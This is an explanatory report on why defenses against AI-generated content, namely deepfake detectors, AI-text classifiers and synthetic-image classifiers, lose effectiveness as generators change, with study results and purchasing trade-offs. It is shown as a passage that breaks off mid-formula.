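# Obsolescence of tailored defenses against fast-changing AI capabilities

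## Tailored defenses and how they become obsolete

A tailored defense is a countermeasure that works against one specific form of a threat. Examples for AI threats include classifiers for machine-written text, deepfake detectors, and the rules DNA manufacturers use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Such a defense can lose most of its value within months because it has to recognize what AI models produce, and those models change quickly. Whoever pays for one has to decide whether to commit, when, and for how long.

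Suppose a public agency pays unemployment benefits and checks the identity of new claimants by video. A claimant photographs an identity document, then films their own face, and software compares the two. A fraudster with a stolen driver's license can submit a deepfake, an AI-made video of the license holder. A vendor offers the agency a detector that scores each video for signs of AI generation. The agency can buy the detector outright, subscribe for three months at a time at a higher monthly price, or wait.

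Real agencies face a similar problem. FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial-crimes bureau, found in reports from financial institutions that criminals had opened accounts with suspected AI-made identities and used them to collect the proceeds of other schemes, such as unemployment fraud. NIST, the US standards institute, requires services that verify people remotely to analyze all the digital media they receive for signs of forgery. An agency under that rule must therefore keep using the tools it has while it waits for better ones. Those tools may not be equally good. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that tests for the US Department of Homeland Security found wide differences in how well products check whether a live person is in front of the camera.

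### Defenses that do not depend on the form of the fake

Some defenses against AI impersonation rely on flaws in current fakes, while others work whatever the fake looks or sounds like. *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), a warning from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), recommends both kinds. It advises people who receive a suspicious message to look for distorted hands, inaccurate shadows and lag in the voice. Those are flaws of particular generators, the AI models that produce the fakes, so the advice loses its value as newer generators shed them. IC3 concedes in the same list that AI-made content is now often hard to identify. It also advises finding a phone number for the supposed caller independently and calling it. That works equally well against a voice clone from 2023 and one from next year, because it checks whether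 the real person made the original call, regardless of how the voice sounded.

Calling back takes staff time, fails if a thief has taken over the phone number, and requires a number that the agency trusted before the suspicious contact. A first-time claimant may have no such number on file, which is one reason a benefits agency might want a detector. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* lists alternatives for such cases, including confirmation codes sent through a separate channel, notices sent to a validated address, and in-person identity checks.

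The two sorts of defense are not always clearly distinct. NIST also requires remote services to look for signs that the video did not come from a real camera, such as software that imitates a webcam. This check does not depend on which generator made the deepfake, but it is tailored to the route by which the deepfake reaches the service, whereas the agency's detector is tailored to a type of content.

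### Measuring a detector

A detector gives each video a score. The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags every video that scores above it. Suppose the agency tries the detector on ten videos. The five deepfakes score 0.95, 0.80, 0.70, 0.45 and 0.20, and the five genuine videos score 0.60, 0.40, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.50, the system flags three of the five deepfakes, a detection rate of 60%, and one of the five genuine videos, a false positive rate of 20%. At 0.35 the two rates are 80% and 40%, and at 0.75 they are 40% and zero. Because the same detector can produce all of these results, a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

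AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector scores a random fake above a random genuine item. The ten videos make 25 pairs of one fake and one genuine video. The fake has the higher score in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Many papers multiply AUROC by 100, so they would report this result as 84.

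The agency will run its detector at a single threshold, and the false positive rate matters a lot because the agency checks so many videos. Suppose it checks 10,000 videos a month, of which 100 are deepfakes. A detector with a 60% detection rate and a 20% false positive rate would catch 60 fraudsters and flag 1,980 honest claimants. Even with a 5% false positive rate, every month it would flag 495 honest people who are waiting for money.

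Detectors may catch few fakes when their false positive rate is kept tolerable. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested seven detectors on AI-made footage of crises. With the false positive rate fixed at 5%, the detectors on average caught between 2.8% and 7.5% of the fakes, depending on the generator. Flagging 5% of videos at random would catch 5% of the fakes. Detecting fake crisis footage is a different task from checking identities, so these rates don't apply to the agency. But the agency can use the same kind of test, setting a false positive rate it can tolerate and measuring how many fakes the detector catches at that rate.

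NIST similarly requires services to test their image-analysis algorithms on genuine media and on "available attack artifacts", and to document which kinds of fake they tried and how many got through. Such a test can only include fakes that already exist.

### Four causes of obsolescence

A detector learns the statistical marks that certain generators leave in their output, and the next generator may leave different ones. In *DF26* (2026), two video detectors with AUROCs of 94.3 and 92.3 on an older benchmark scored 49.8 and 63.1 on videos from generators they had not been trained on. GSA's *Identity Fraud Detection Playbook* (2025), a guide for US federal agencies, says that traditional techniques that rely on a file's statistical fingerprints are insufficient against modern manipulated media.

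This sort of decay is easy for a detector's users to miss. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested several detectors, without retraining them, on images posted on the social network X between 2023 and 2025. The detection rate of one, RINE, fell from about 75% to 39%, while false positive rates stayed roughly level. An agency whose detector declined this way would pay more fraudsters but hear no more complaints from honest claimants than before, so it would discover the problem late or not at all.

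A frozen defense, which nobody updates after building it, is fully exposed to new generators, while one that is updated as they appear is less exposed. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) compared a frozen detector with regularly updated versions of the same system. The frozen detector's performance gradually declined on generator families absent from its training data, and the updated versions made up the loss. However, the updated versions had been trained on output from those families, so the comparison measures how quickly updates restore performance after a new generator appears, not whether an updated detector can recognize a generator before anyone has collected its output.

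Adversaries also adapt to a defense once it is in use. FinCEN recommends that banks use live checks, in which a customer has to respond over video or audio. It also warns that a criminal with an AI-made identity document may claim repeated technical glitches, or ask to switch to another means of communication, to avoid the check. Fraudsters facing the agency's detector could submit slightly altered videos until one passes, and they would learn faster if the system immediately told rejected applicants that the video was the problem.

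Attackers can switch to a route that a defense doesn't cover, even if the defense still works. EU payment rules require strong customer authentication, in which a payer confirms a transaction with two independent proofs, such as a password and a phone. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported that this remained effective against the kinds of fraud it was meant to stop (EBA, 2025). But fraud in which the criminal manipulates the payer was rising, and it will need other measures. Total losses grew from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024 but stayed at about 0.002% of the value of transactions, so the old protection had not collapsed. The benefits agency faces a similar risk. NIST describes attackers who pose as employers and persuade real people to hand over their identity evidence. If such a victim can also be persuaded to do the video check, a deepfake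 detector won't help, because the face on the screen is genuine.

Finally, a tailored defense can become obsolete when a better or cheaper one appears. Chrysidis and colleagues gave the same images to general-purpose AI models not built for the task. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, caught 55% of the AI-made images with a false positive rate of 15%, while the best dedicated detector caught 53% with a false positive rate of 28%. Some of the test images may have been in the general models' training data, which would inflate their results, and their detection rates also fell over the three years. Even so, an organization would have had reason to regret paying for a dedicated detector.

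An obsolete detector can be replaced with a different kind of defense. Kimery (2026) reported in *Login.gov adds mobile driver's licenses as AI fraud reshapes federal identity proofing* that the US government's shared sign-in service had begun to accept digital driver's licenses. The issuing state signs each license cryptographically, so a service can check the signature instead of judging a picture of a card. A valid signature does not prove that the person holding the phone is the owner, so some form of face check may remain, though the service would rely on it less.

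### When each clock starts

These causes begin to act at different times. Fraudsters can start adapting to a detector only once it is deployed. New generators arrive, fraud moves to other routes and better defenses appear whether or not anyone has built a detector. If the vendor trained its detector in January and the agency switches it on in July, the detector is already six months behind the generators.

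That limits what the agency can learn by waiting. It can watch new generators come out, see where fraud is heading, compare rival products, and buy later with that knowledge. But it can learn how fraudsters will respond to its detector only by running it, or from someone else who does. If banks already use the same product, fraudsters started adapting to it when the first bank switched it on, and they will have made much of that adaptation by the time the agency buys it.

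The distinction blurs in one case, when fraud leaves the video channel. Fraudsters may switch because another route has become easier, which would have happened anyway, or because the detector is catching them. In the second case the defense itself caused the move, so the time to obsolescence runs from deployment, as it does with adaptation. The European payment figures do not show how much of the shift toward manipulating payers came from each cause.

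Whether retraining helps also depends on why the detector became obsolete. If new generators have made it less accurate, retraining on fresh samples can restore it. If adversaries are adapting to it, retraining helps only until they adapt again. Retraining does not help once fraud has moved elsewhere. If a better product has appeared, the old detector may still work as promised but no longer be worth its fee.

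### Sunk cost, useful life and the three choices

Obsolescence would matter less if the agency could recover what it spent on the defense, but much of that spending is a sunk cost. The agency cannot get back the license fee, the procurement costs, or the hours spent tuning a threshold and training staff on one vendor's alerts. Trigeorgis observes in *Real Options*, an introduction to the economics of flexible investment, that general-purpose assets keep more of their value when abandoned than special-purpose ones. A tailored defense is special-purpose almost by definition. Parts of the project may still keep their value, though. For example, a connection to the claims system that accepts any vendor's detector keeps its value after the agency retires the first detector.

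The useful life of a defense is the time from its deployment until it no longer prevents enough harm to justify its running cost. That depends on expense, false alarms and staff workload as well as the detection rate. A detector that catches 30% of deepfakes may be worth keeping if it is cheap to run and rarely flags honest people, while one that catches 70% may not be if it creates too many reviews for staff to handle. The obsolescence rate is the chance per year that a working defense stops being useful. If that chance stays constant, the expected useful life is its inverse, so a rate of 50% a year means an average of two years.

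The agency has three choices. The first is to build now, which here means buying the detector outright. This would protect the agency immediately but put the full price at risk from the start.

The agency can defer, postponing the commitment while keeping the ability to make it later. Trigeorgis uses the example of an oil company with a one-year lease on undeveloped land. The company can wait to see where the oil price goes, drill if it rises far enough, and save the planned outlay if it falls. The agency saves its outlay in the same way, but deepfakes that the detector would have caught keep getting through in the meantime.

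The agency can instead make a renewable commitment, a small, time-limited outlay that lapses unless the agency renews it after a check. In Trigeorgis's terms, this resembles staged investment, where each payment buys the right to decide about the next one and the investor can stop midway if new information is unfavorable. The agency would pay for three months, test the detector on recent deepfakes, and then renew for another three months or let the contract end. It would give up the lower price of an outright purchase and have to pay for each test.

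## The record of AI-text detectors

Researchers can measure how a text detector ages by having successive AI models rewrite the same documents and counting how many of the rewrites it still catches. A single model release can take a detector from catching nearly all of them to almost none, but another detector may still work after nearly two years without updates.

### How the detectors work

One type of detector tests how predictable the words in a text are. It can score text from any source with a language model, which gives every possible next word a probability. A word's surprise is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, so a word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprise of 10 bits. Language models tend to pick probable words, so low average surprise suggests that a machine wrote the text. Epoch AI, a research group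 that tracks AI progress, reports that the commercial detector GPTZero relies on how surprising the words are and how much the surprise varies through the text. Two free detectors, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, score text with fixed language models and don't need to be trained on examples of machine writing.

The other type is a classifier trained on examples. Its developer collects texts by people, has AI models write counterparts, and trains a neural network to score the machine-written ones higher. The commercial detectors Pangram and Originality.ai work this way. Predictability tests seem less vulnerable to new generators than classifiers do, because they aren't fitted to a particular generator, but they still depend on new models choosing words that an older scoring model rates as likely.

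### OpenAI's withdrawn classifier

On January 31, 2023, two months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI released a free classifier for machine-written text. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the company trained it on pairs of human and machine texts about the same topic, using models from several developers. On a set of difficult English texts, it identified 26% of the AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. At those rates, if a teacher checked 1,000 essays and 100 were machine-written, the classifier would catch 26 of those and wrongly flag 81 essays written by students. OpenAI withdrew it on July 20, 2023, citing its "low rate of accuracy".

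The classifier performed badly from the start, so its short life shows little about how quickly detectors become outdated. An older OpenAI detector, released in 2019 and trained on GPT-2 output, is more informative. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, ran it unchanged on scientific abstracts that much newer models had rewritten. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human abstracts, it caught a median of 0.1% of the rewrites, fewer than random flagging at the same rate would have caught.

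*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) also tested a classifier trained on GPT-2 text. Even at a strict threshold of 0.9, it flagged 90% of human passages as AI-written. Although its errors were the opposite of the other classifier's, both failed because their scores no longer separated human text from machine text. Each flagged almost everything or almost nothing, depending on the threshold.

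### Detection across 23 model versions

Nakajima and Mizuno's main experiments test detectors against three years of model releases. They took 4,000 abstracts published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) between 2009 and 2018, well before ChatGPT. They had 23 model versions rewrite each abstract by reducing it to bullet points and expanding those into a new abstract. The versions, 14 from OpenAI, 5 from Alibaba and 4 from Meta, were released between June 2023 and August 2026.

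The researchers built the detectors by training copies of RoBERTa, a small language model, on human abstracts paired with rewrites. They tested each detector on papers excluded from its training data, and repeated the experiments with ten random splits of the papers. They set the threshold at the level that flagged 1% of thousands of other human abstracts. The scenarios differed only in which versions supplied the training rewrites.

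| Scenario | Training rewrites came from | Detection rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Current version | The version under test | Median 99.9% |
| Past and current versions | The version under test and all earlier ones from the same company | Median 99.3% |
| Past versions only | Earlier versions from the same company | Above 85% for 18 of 20 versions; 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer |
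| Frozen | The company's earliest version in the study | Trained on GPT-4: at most 0.6% for any version from GPT-5 on. Trained on Qwen2.5: 86% for Qwen3.8 |

"Past versions only" describes the usual situation just after a release, when people are already using a new model but the detector's maker has not yet collected its output. In most cases, this limit reduced detection only modestly, and the median rate was 95.4% across the 18 versions on which detectors remained effective. Detection dropped abruptly on the other two, GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, four months after OpenAI's previous version in the study. Muse-Glimmer, released in August 2026, was the first model in Meta's Muse family with downloadable weights. Detectors trained on Meta's earlier versions had caught 99.2% of rewrites by Llama 4, the release before Muse-Glimmer.

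An institution watching for a gradual decline in its detection rate would therefore have had no warning. Nakajima and Mizuno recommend judging whether a detector still applies by which models have appeared since its last validation, not by how much time has passed. The results for the frozen detectors support this: the one trained on GPT-4, from June 2023, was useless against GPT-5 about two years later, while the one trained on Qwen2.5, an Alibaba model from September 2024, still caught most of the rewrites by Qwen3.8 after almost as long. Any yearly obsolescence rate averages long stable periods with sudden failures.

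The collapses also occurred at a looser threshold. At a 5% false positive rate, detectors trained on past model versions caught only 57.9% of the GPT-5 rewrites and 14.0% of the Muse-Glimmer ones. Both drops also appeared with two simpler rewriting prompts. The setting otherwise favored the detectors, because they were trained and tested on the same kind of text from the same journal.

The study covered only one kind of writing and left out other companies, including Google and Anthropic. The near-perfect results for up-to-date detectors may also overstate their accuracy. In a smaller run with 500 abstracts, detectors trained on the current version caught a median of 97.3% of the rewrites from the original prompts, but 88.1% and 75.9% of those from the simpler ones.

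A detector trained on new models can also miss text from old ones. Detectors trained on any of the three GPT-5.6 versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Nakajima and Mizuno compared 104 pairs of versions from the same company. In 47 pairs, the detector trained on the older version caught fewer than half of the newer version's rewrites, and in 41 pairs, the detector trained on the newer version caught fewer than half of the older version's. A journal that checks its archive, or whose authors still use older models, needs a detector whose maker keeps the old examples when adding new ones.

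### Whether predictability tests age better

Nakajima and Mizuno also ran four public detectors without retraining them, including Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT. Each missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites of every version. Binoculars caught a median of 2.5%, and Fast-DetectGPT 4.3%.

*WaveDetect* (2026) reported more favorable results for a new detector that analyzes the pattern of word probabilities through a text. The detector's basic form kept a high and steady AUROC across versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, and Binoculars was competitive with it. But *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, a University of Waterloo thesis, found that Binoculars fails on newer models.

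Part of the disagreement comes from the measure. The thesis found that detectors with a high AUROC may catch almost nothing when the false positive rate must be low. In Nakajima and Mizuno's results, for example, RADAR, one of their four public detectors, had an AUROC of 0.898 on Llama 4's rewrites but caught only 17.0% of them at a 1% false positive rate. The choice of text must matter too, because Binoculars had a median AUROC of only 0.67 on the rewritten abstracts. A steady AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a predictability test will keep working, at least for anyone who must keep false accusations rare.

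### Vocabulary as an explanation

Nakajima and Mizuno suspected that detection carries over from one model to another when the two favor the same words. To test this, they counted how often each word appeared in each version's rewrites and measured the distance between every pair of versions. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). If P and Q are two models' word frequencies and M is the average of the two, then

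JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M),

where D(P‖M) is the average, over words drawn from P, of the base-2 logarithm of the word's frequency in P divided by its frequency in M. The result is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when the models share no words. Suppose two models could write only "show" and "reveal". If one used each word half the time and the other always used "reveal", the JSD would be about 0.31.

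Across the 253 pairs of versions, detection tended to be worse when the distance was larger. The rank correlation was −0.85, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orderings. It was −0.80 after adjusting for the time between releases, the company and the length of the rewrites. The two versions at which detection collapsed, Muse-Glimmer and GPT-5, were also the two farthest from any predecessor at the same company.

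Vocabulary also explains why a model's generation matters more for detection than the company that made it. A detector trained on text from the November 2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Llama 3.3, a Meta model from the same month, while one trained on GPT-4 text caught 0.2% of those by GPT-5.4. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) found groups of GPT models within which a detector trained on any one model worked well on the others.

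These are correlations, and similar models may share much besides vocabulary. But the researchers also built a detector that used only vocabulary. For each word, it compared how often human and machine sentences contained it. If a word appeared in 4% of machine sentences and 2% of human ones, finding it doubled the odds that a machine wrote the text. The detector caught a median of 92.9% of rewrites when trained on the current version. When it was trained only on past versions, the rate fell to 4.4% for GPT-5 and 1.8% for Muse-Glimmer.

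Nakajima and Mizuno suggest using the JSD, a vocabulary measure, as an early signal that a detector should be rechecked against a new model. It requires only a sample of the new model's rewrites, but an institution with such a sample could also run its detector on it and measure the detection rate directly. The JSD is more useful for deciding which of many new models to test first, or when the detector charges for every document. How well it predicts failures on future releases is still unknown.

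### Covering every version at once

If detectors work well on the models they were trained on, an institution might train one for every model. Nakajima and Mizuno simulated a screen that ran 23 detectors, one per version, and flagged an abstract if any of them did. It caught at least 98.6% of the rewrites from every version. But each detector makes its own mistakes, and the share of human abstracts flagged rose from 1.4% with one detector to 11.9% with all 23. If the mistakes had been independent, the screen would have flagged about 21% of human abstracts (1 − 0.99²³). It flagged fewer because the detectors often flagged the same ones.

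The alternative was one detector trained on rewrites from all 23 versions. It flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but it missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites even though its training data included some. Training it on all the available rewrites, rather than one per paper, did not solve the problem. More varied training data also did not help with a new generation. A detector trained on rewrites from all 11 versions released before GPT-5, from all three companies, caught 26.7% of GPT-5's rewrites, almost the same share as one trained only on those from OpenAI's versions.

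Much of the 23 detectors' false-flag problem came from how the researchers set the thresholds. Each detector had its own, and nothing limited the total number of false flags. In a supplementary test, they ranked each score against that detector's scores for human abstracts, took the highest of the 23 ranks, and set a single threshold for the whole screen. False flags fell to 1.1%, and the median detection rate was 99.3%. The screen then missed 16.4% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, about half as many as the single detector. Running many detectors is therefore workable with one shared threshold, but the institution has to train another detector and reset the threshold whenever an important model appears.

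### Commercial detectors

Most institutions would buy a detector rather than train one, so Nakajima and Mizuno also tested Pangram, which the NeurIPS conference had used to screen some of its 2026 submissions. They ran version 3.3.2 on 5,000 human abstracts and 400 rewrites from each of the 23 models. It wrongly flagged one human abstract, a false positive rate of 0.02%. The share of rewrites it labeled fully human ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer.

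Newer models were not consistently harder for Pangram to detect. GPT-5 had defeated the researchers' own detectors when those were trained only on earlier versions, but Pangram's makers had months to collect GPT-5's output. Pangram's miss rate also varied by subject, from 45.2% of the rewritten abstracts in health sciences to 26.5% in social sciences.

*Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) found that when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on March 5, 2026, Pangram labeled only 34.0% of the model's abstracts as AI-written or AI-assisted, although the detector was nearly perfect on older models. Detection improved a lot after version 3.3.2 came out in May. Pangram had reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text at the time of the model's release, and Ren and colleagues suggest that their prompt, type of text or text length may explain the difference. The company retired version 3.3.2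 on September 30, within five months of releasing it.

Commercial detectors look much more durable in broader tests. Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages written before 2020, from news articles and novels to restaurant reviews and résumés. They had four current 2025 models write matching passages, then tested three commercial detectors on both sets. With the threshold at 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on the model. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of human passages and missed between 0.3% and 2.9% of AI ones. Originality.ai flagged only 0.1% of human passages but missed between 3% and 37% of AI ones, so even a paid, maintained detector can perform poorly on some models.

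In July 2026, Epoch AI tested the same three companies' products on newer models. It used 495 human passages by 99 authors, all written before 2022, and had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write passages of about 500 words. The detectors missed 0% to 1% of the AI passages written from a short, plain prompt, and 10% to 18% of those in which the models imitated a particular author's style. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 4%.

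The detectors' makers had evidently kept up with nearly a year of new models, at least for plainly prompted text. But neither test followed a fixed version of a detector over time, so the results are evidence that a detector can keep working if it is maintained, and little evidence of how long it would work without updates.

Epoch AI tested the same version of Pangram as Nakajima and Mizuno. Pangram missed none of the 297 plainly prompted passages in Epoch AI's test, but it missed at least 6.5% of each model's rewrites in Nakajima and Mizuno's. The most likely explanation is that Epoch AI's models composed new text, while Nakajima and Mizuno's models reworded abstracts whose content came from people. Scientific writing was also the hardest genre for all three detectors when Epoch AI's models imitated authors. Buyers cannot assume that a detection rate from one use will hold for another, even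 with the same version of the same product.

In tests, the next release, Pangram 4, also rarely flagged human text but detected AI text unevenly. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran it on 20,100 web pages from a control period and counted the two it flagged as errors. On math-heavy scientific text, *SnapJudge* (2026) found that it labeled at most a quarter of passages from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 as AI-written or mixed. The study's own detector initially caught 27% of GPT-6 Astra's proofs. After the researchers added 1,150 passages from the two new models, about 1.5% of the training data, it caught 65% and still flagged none of the human passages in the test sets. A small update can therefore recover much of the lost detection if someone notices the loss and collects the right examples.

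When Jabarian and Imas capped every detector's false positive rate at 0.5%, only Pangram met the cap without losing accuracy. They did not expect their results to stay constant, and they recommended regular public audits, similar to stress tests for banks.

### Detectors that adapt during use

Retraining always lags behind new models because the developer has to collect labeled examples first. Ren and colleagues tried to shorten the lag with test-time adaptation, in which a detector adjusts itself using the unlabeled texts people submit to it.

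Suppose 500 students submit essays, and 100 of them used the same new chatbot. Each of those 100 essays might pass for human when read alone, but together they share habits that the other 400 lack. The detector starts with a separate collection of texts known to be human and searches for a rule that labels all of them human but as few of the submissions as possible. Essays written by students resemble the known human texts, so the rule labels them human too. The rule can exclude the chatbot's essays by their shared habits, so the detector doesn't need labeled examples of them.

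Detection works only if human and machine writing differ. Ren and colleagues measure the difference by total variation distance, which is 0 when the two kinds of text have identical distributions and 1 when the distributions do not overlap. No detector's accuracy, averaged over human and machine text, can exceed (1 + distance)/2. At a distance of 0.4, the best possible detector would be right 70% of the time, and at 0 it could only guess. In their experiments, a detector that had examples of both kinds of text could still separate them almost perfectly, even in single sentences.

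A conventional classifier trained on text from Llama 3.3 caught 55% of sentences from another model, gpt-oss-120b. The adaptive detectors, after adjusting to unlabeled text from a new model, did about as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples from that model, or better. Pangram's detection rate fell from 96.0% to 27.0% on text rewritten to evade it, while an adaptive detector caught 93.3%. Training an adaptive detector took about 20 minutes on a single graphics processor.

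Changes in human writing are harder to deal with. Developers usually take their human examples from before 2022 to be confident that no chatbot was involved, and those examples are getting old. They can generate as much new machine text as they like, but to get recent text they know is human, they may have to pay writers and make sure those writers do not use AI.

Ren and colleagues estimated how much a detector's accuracy falls over time by supposing that chatbots had arrived in 2010. They trained a conventional classifier on human abstracts from that year and tested it on later ones. It wrongly flagged 14.1% of human sentences from 2010 as AI-written, and 26.6% of those from 2020. An adaptive detector's error rate barely changed, from 9.8% to 10.2%. A widely used statistical method for estimating the share of AI-written text in a corpus gave 15.1% for sentences from 2020, when the true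 share was close to zero.

New generators mostly cause a detector to miss more machine text, while drift in human writing harms honest writers by causing it to flag more of their work as AI-generated. The second problem appears to develop slowly, and commercial products may have avoided the worst of it so far. Pangram's estimates of AI use in recent abstracts were close to the adaptive method's and well below the conventional classifiers'.

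The version of test-time adaptation that resisted drift in human writing was worse at catching machine text and still flagged about 10% of human sentences. That rate is far too high for accusing individuals, although verdicts on whole documents could be more accurate. The method also needs a batch of submissions in which enough people used similar tools, so it suits a conference with thousands of papers better than an editor who receives one suspicious manuscript.

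### General models as detectors

General-purpose models had already begun to rival dedicated detectors of AI-made images, and they now match the best text detectors too. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose models whether a person or an AI had written a text. The models received one document at a time with a fixed prompt, and had no special training, examples or web access. The main comparison covered 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews.

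Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Gemini flagged one as AI-generated and Pangram flagged none. The models had probably seen some of these public datasets during training, so the researchers also tested them on 200 stories newer than the training data. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. One author works at Pangram Labs and another at Google DeepMind, so both companies had an interest in the comparison.

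General models quickly became good at telling who wrote a piece of prose. On a smaller sample of 860 documents, accuracy rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Across 61 models, accuracy correlated at 0.94 with a general index of AI capability. Companies are making better detectors as a by-product of improving their models, and a buyer gets the improvement by switching to the newest model.

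Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 documents at $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram 4.1, using each company's standard price. But the gap depends heavily on what a buyer pays. The fees that Jabarian and Imas reported for Pangram in 2025 come to roughly half a cent per 100 words, about a tenth of the standard price used by Desai and colleagues. At the older rate, the two options would cost about the same.

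General models share some of the weaknesses of specialized ones. When a person had supplied the ideas and an AI had written or polished the prose, the leading closed models recognized the AI's part in only 77% to 81% of cases. Some of those edits were very light, so the figure is lower than it would be for full rewrites. Still, Nakajima and Mizuno's rewritten abstracts belong to this category, so a general model might not have caught Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. General models may also be worse at recognizing text from newer generators, though Claude Opus 5.5 could usually name the company behind text from two models released after it.

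Sending a confidential document to a model for an AI check may give the model enough text to identify an anonymous author. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous conference reviews. An organization could avoid sending text to an outside company by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, but those models were less accurate at detecting AI text. The best, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached 83% accuracy on prose, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash misjudged about 14% of the fully human texts.

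For ordinary English prose, these results make it hard to justify building a new detector or signing a long contract for one. A specialized detector can still be worth buying if it does better on the buyer's own documents, if the buyer needs a false positive rate verified on many thousands of texts, or if the text has to stay in-house. *SnapJudge*'s retrained detector for mathematical writing shows that a narrow tool can be improved with little new data. But the buyer should compare any specialized detector with the best general model then available, and pay extra only for the improvement in performance.

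## The record of deepfake and synthetic-image classifiers

Image and video detectors tend to fail when the technique for making fakes changes, because the new technique doesn't leave the traces they rely on. The speed of the decline is harder to establish, since most tests of old detectors on new fakes also change the kind of media. In the most direct measurement, on images from one social network, detection rates fell by about 15 to 35 percentage points in two and a half years.

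### What the classifiers look for

Early deepfakes were mostly face swaps. Software cut the face out of each frame of a real video, used a neural network to generate another person's face in its place, and pasted the result back. This left traces around the edge of the pasted area. In the face swaps that Li, Chang and Lyu (2018) made for *In Ictu Oculi*, a slight difference in color usually revealed the edge of the pasted rectangle until they masked and blurred it. *Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (Fontana, Diko and colleagues, 2025) lists other traces that detectors have used, including warped faces, odd head positions and irregular skin texture.

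Many of these fakes came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. GANs typically leave a faint grid-like pattern in the pixels, which a classifier can learn to detect. Diffusion models instead make an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Their images often lack the grid, and a detector that had learned to look for it would miss those images.

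In a face swap, only the face is fake, so a detector can look for places where it doesn't match its surroundings. Newer video models generate the face and the background together, which leaves no such boundary. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, warn that methods designed for local changes to a face may not work on wholly synthetic images.

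Generators of the same type and period can also leave different traces. In *HumanForge*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 16 sets of fake videos of people, nearly all from different recent models. The best detector, OmniAID, was 99.8% accurate on generators it had trained on, but averaged 63% when trained on one set and tested on the other 15. No time had passed between training and testing, so a detector can miss a rival model's output as easily as a newer model's.

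The traces are also fragile. Heavy video compression cut OmniAID's accuracy from 99.8% to 75.6%, even on familiar generators. A benefits agency that compresses claimants' videos on upload could therefore make its own detector less accurate.

### The blinking test

A 2018 method detected deepfakes by their unnatural blinking, a flaw that was easy to fix. People at rest blink about 17 times a minute, and each blink lasts 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. Li and colleagues estimated that a random photo would catch someone with their eyes closed about 7.5% of the time. The share is even lower online because people rarely post photos with closed eyes. Deepfake software trained on online photos therefore had few examples of closed eyes, and the faces it generated hardly blinked.

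The method found the eyes in each frame and used a neural network to judge whether they were open, taking earlier frames into account. It achieved an AUROC of 0.99 at telling open eyes from closed ones, but this figure does not measure how well it told fake videos from genuine ones.

Li and colleagues published the blink-detection method in June 2018. That September, Lyu's *Detecting deepfake videos in the blink of an eye* reported a detection rate above 95% and explained how to defeat the test by training the generator on pictures of closed eyes or on video. It is unclear when blinking deepfakes became common.

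By June 2019 Lyu had moved on to other flaws, which the summary on The World's *Siwei Lyu* page describes as hard for forgers to fix. In 2026, the University at Buffalo's *Prof. Siwei Lyu on the Future of Deepfakes* quoted him as saying that looking harder at pixels "will no longer be adequate".

### Whether a detector can recognize future generators

Fontana and colleagues tested how well detectors trained on existing fakes recognize later ones. They gave detectors six public datasets of real and fake media, released between July 2018 and February 2024, in order of release. In each of 80 simulated months, they trained the detectors on a small sample drawn mostly from the newest datasets, and they retested them each time a new dataset appeared.

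The study included more than 600 simulations with four models light enough to run on most smartphones. Neural networks tend to lose accuracy on earlier data as they are trained on new data, so seven of the eight training methods included some protection against this. Some mixed stored examples from earlier datasets into the training, and others limited changes to the parts of the network that mattered most for detecting earlier fakes.

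To measure foresight, the researchers averaged the detector's AUROC over all the datasets that had not yet come out. If C is the detector at a given time and D₁ to Dₙ are the n datasets still to come, then

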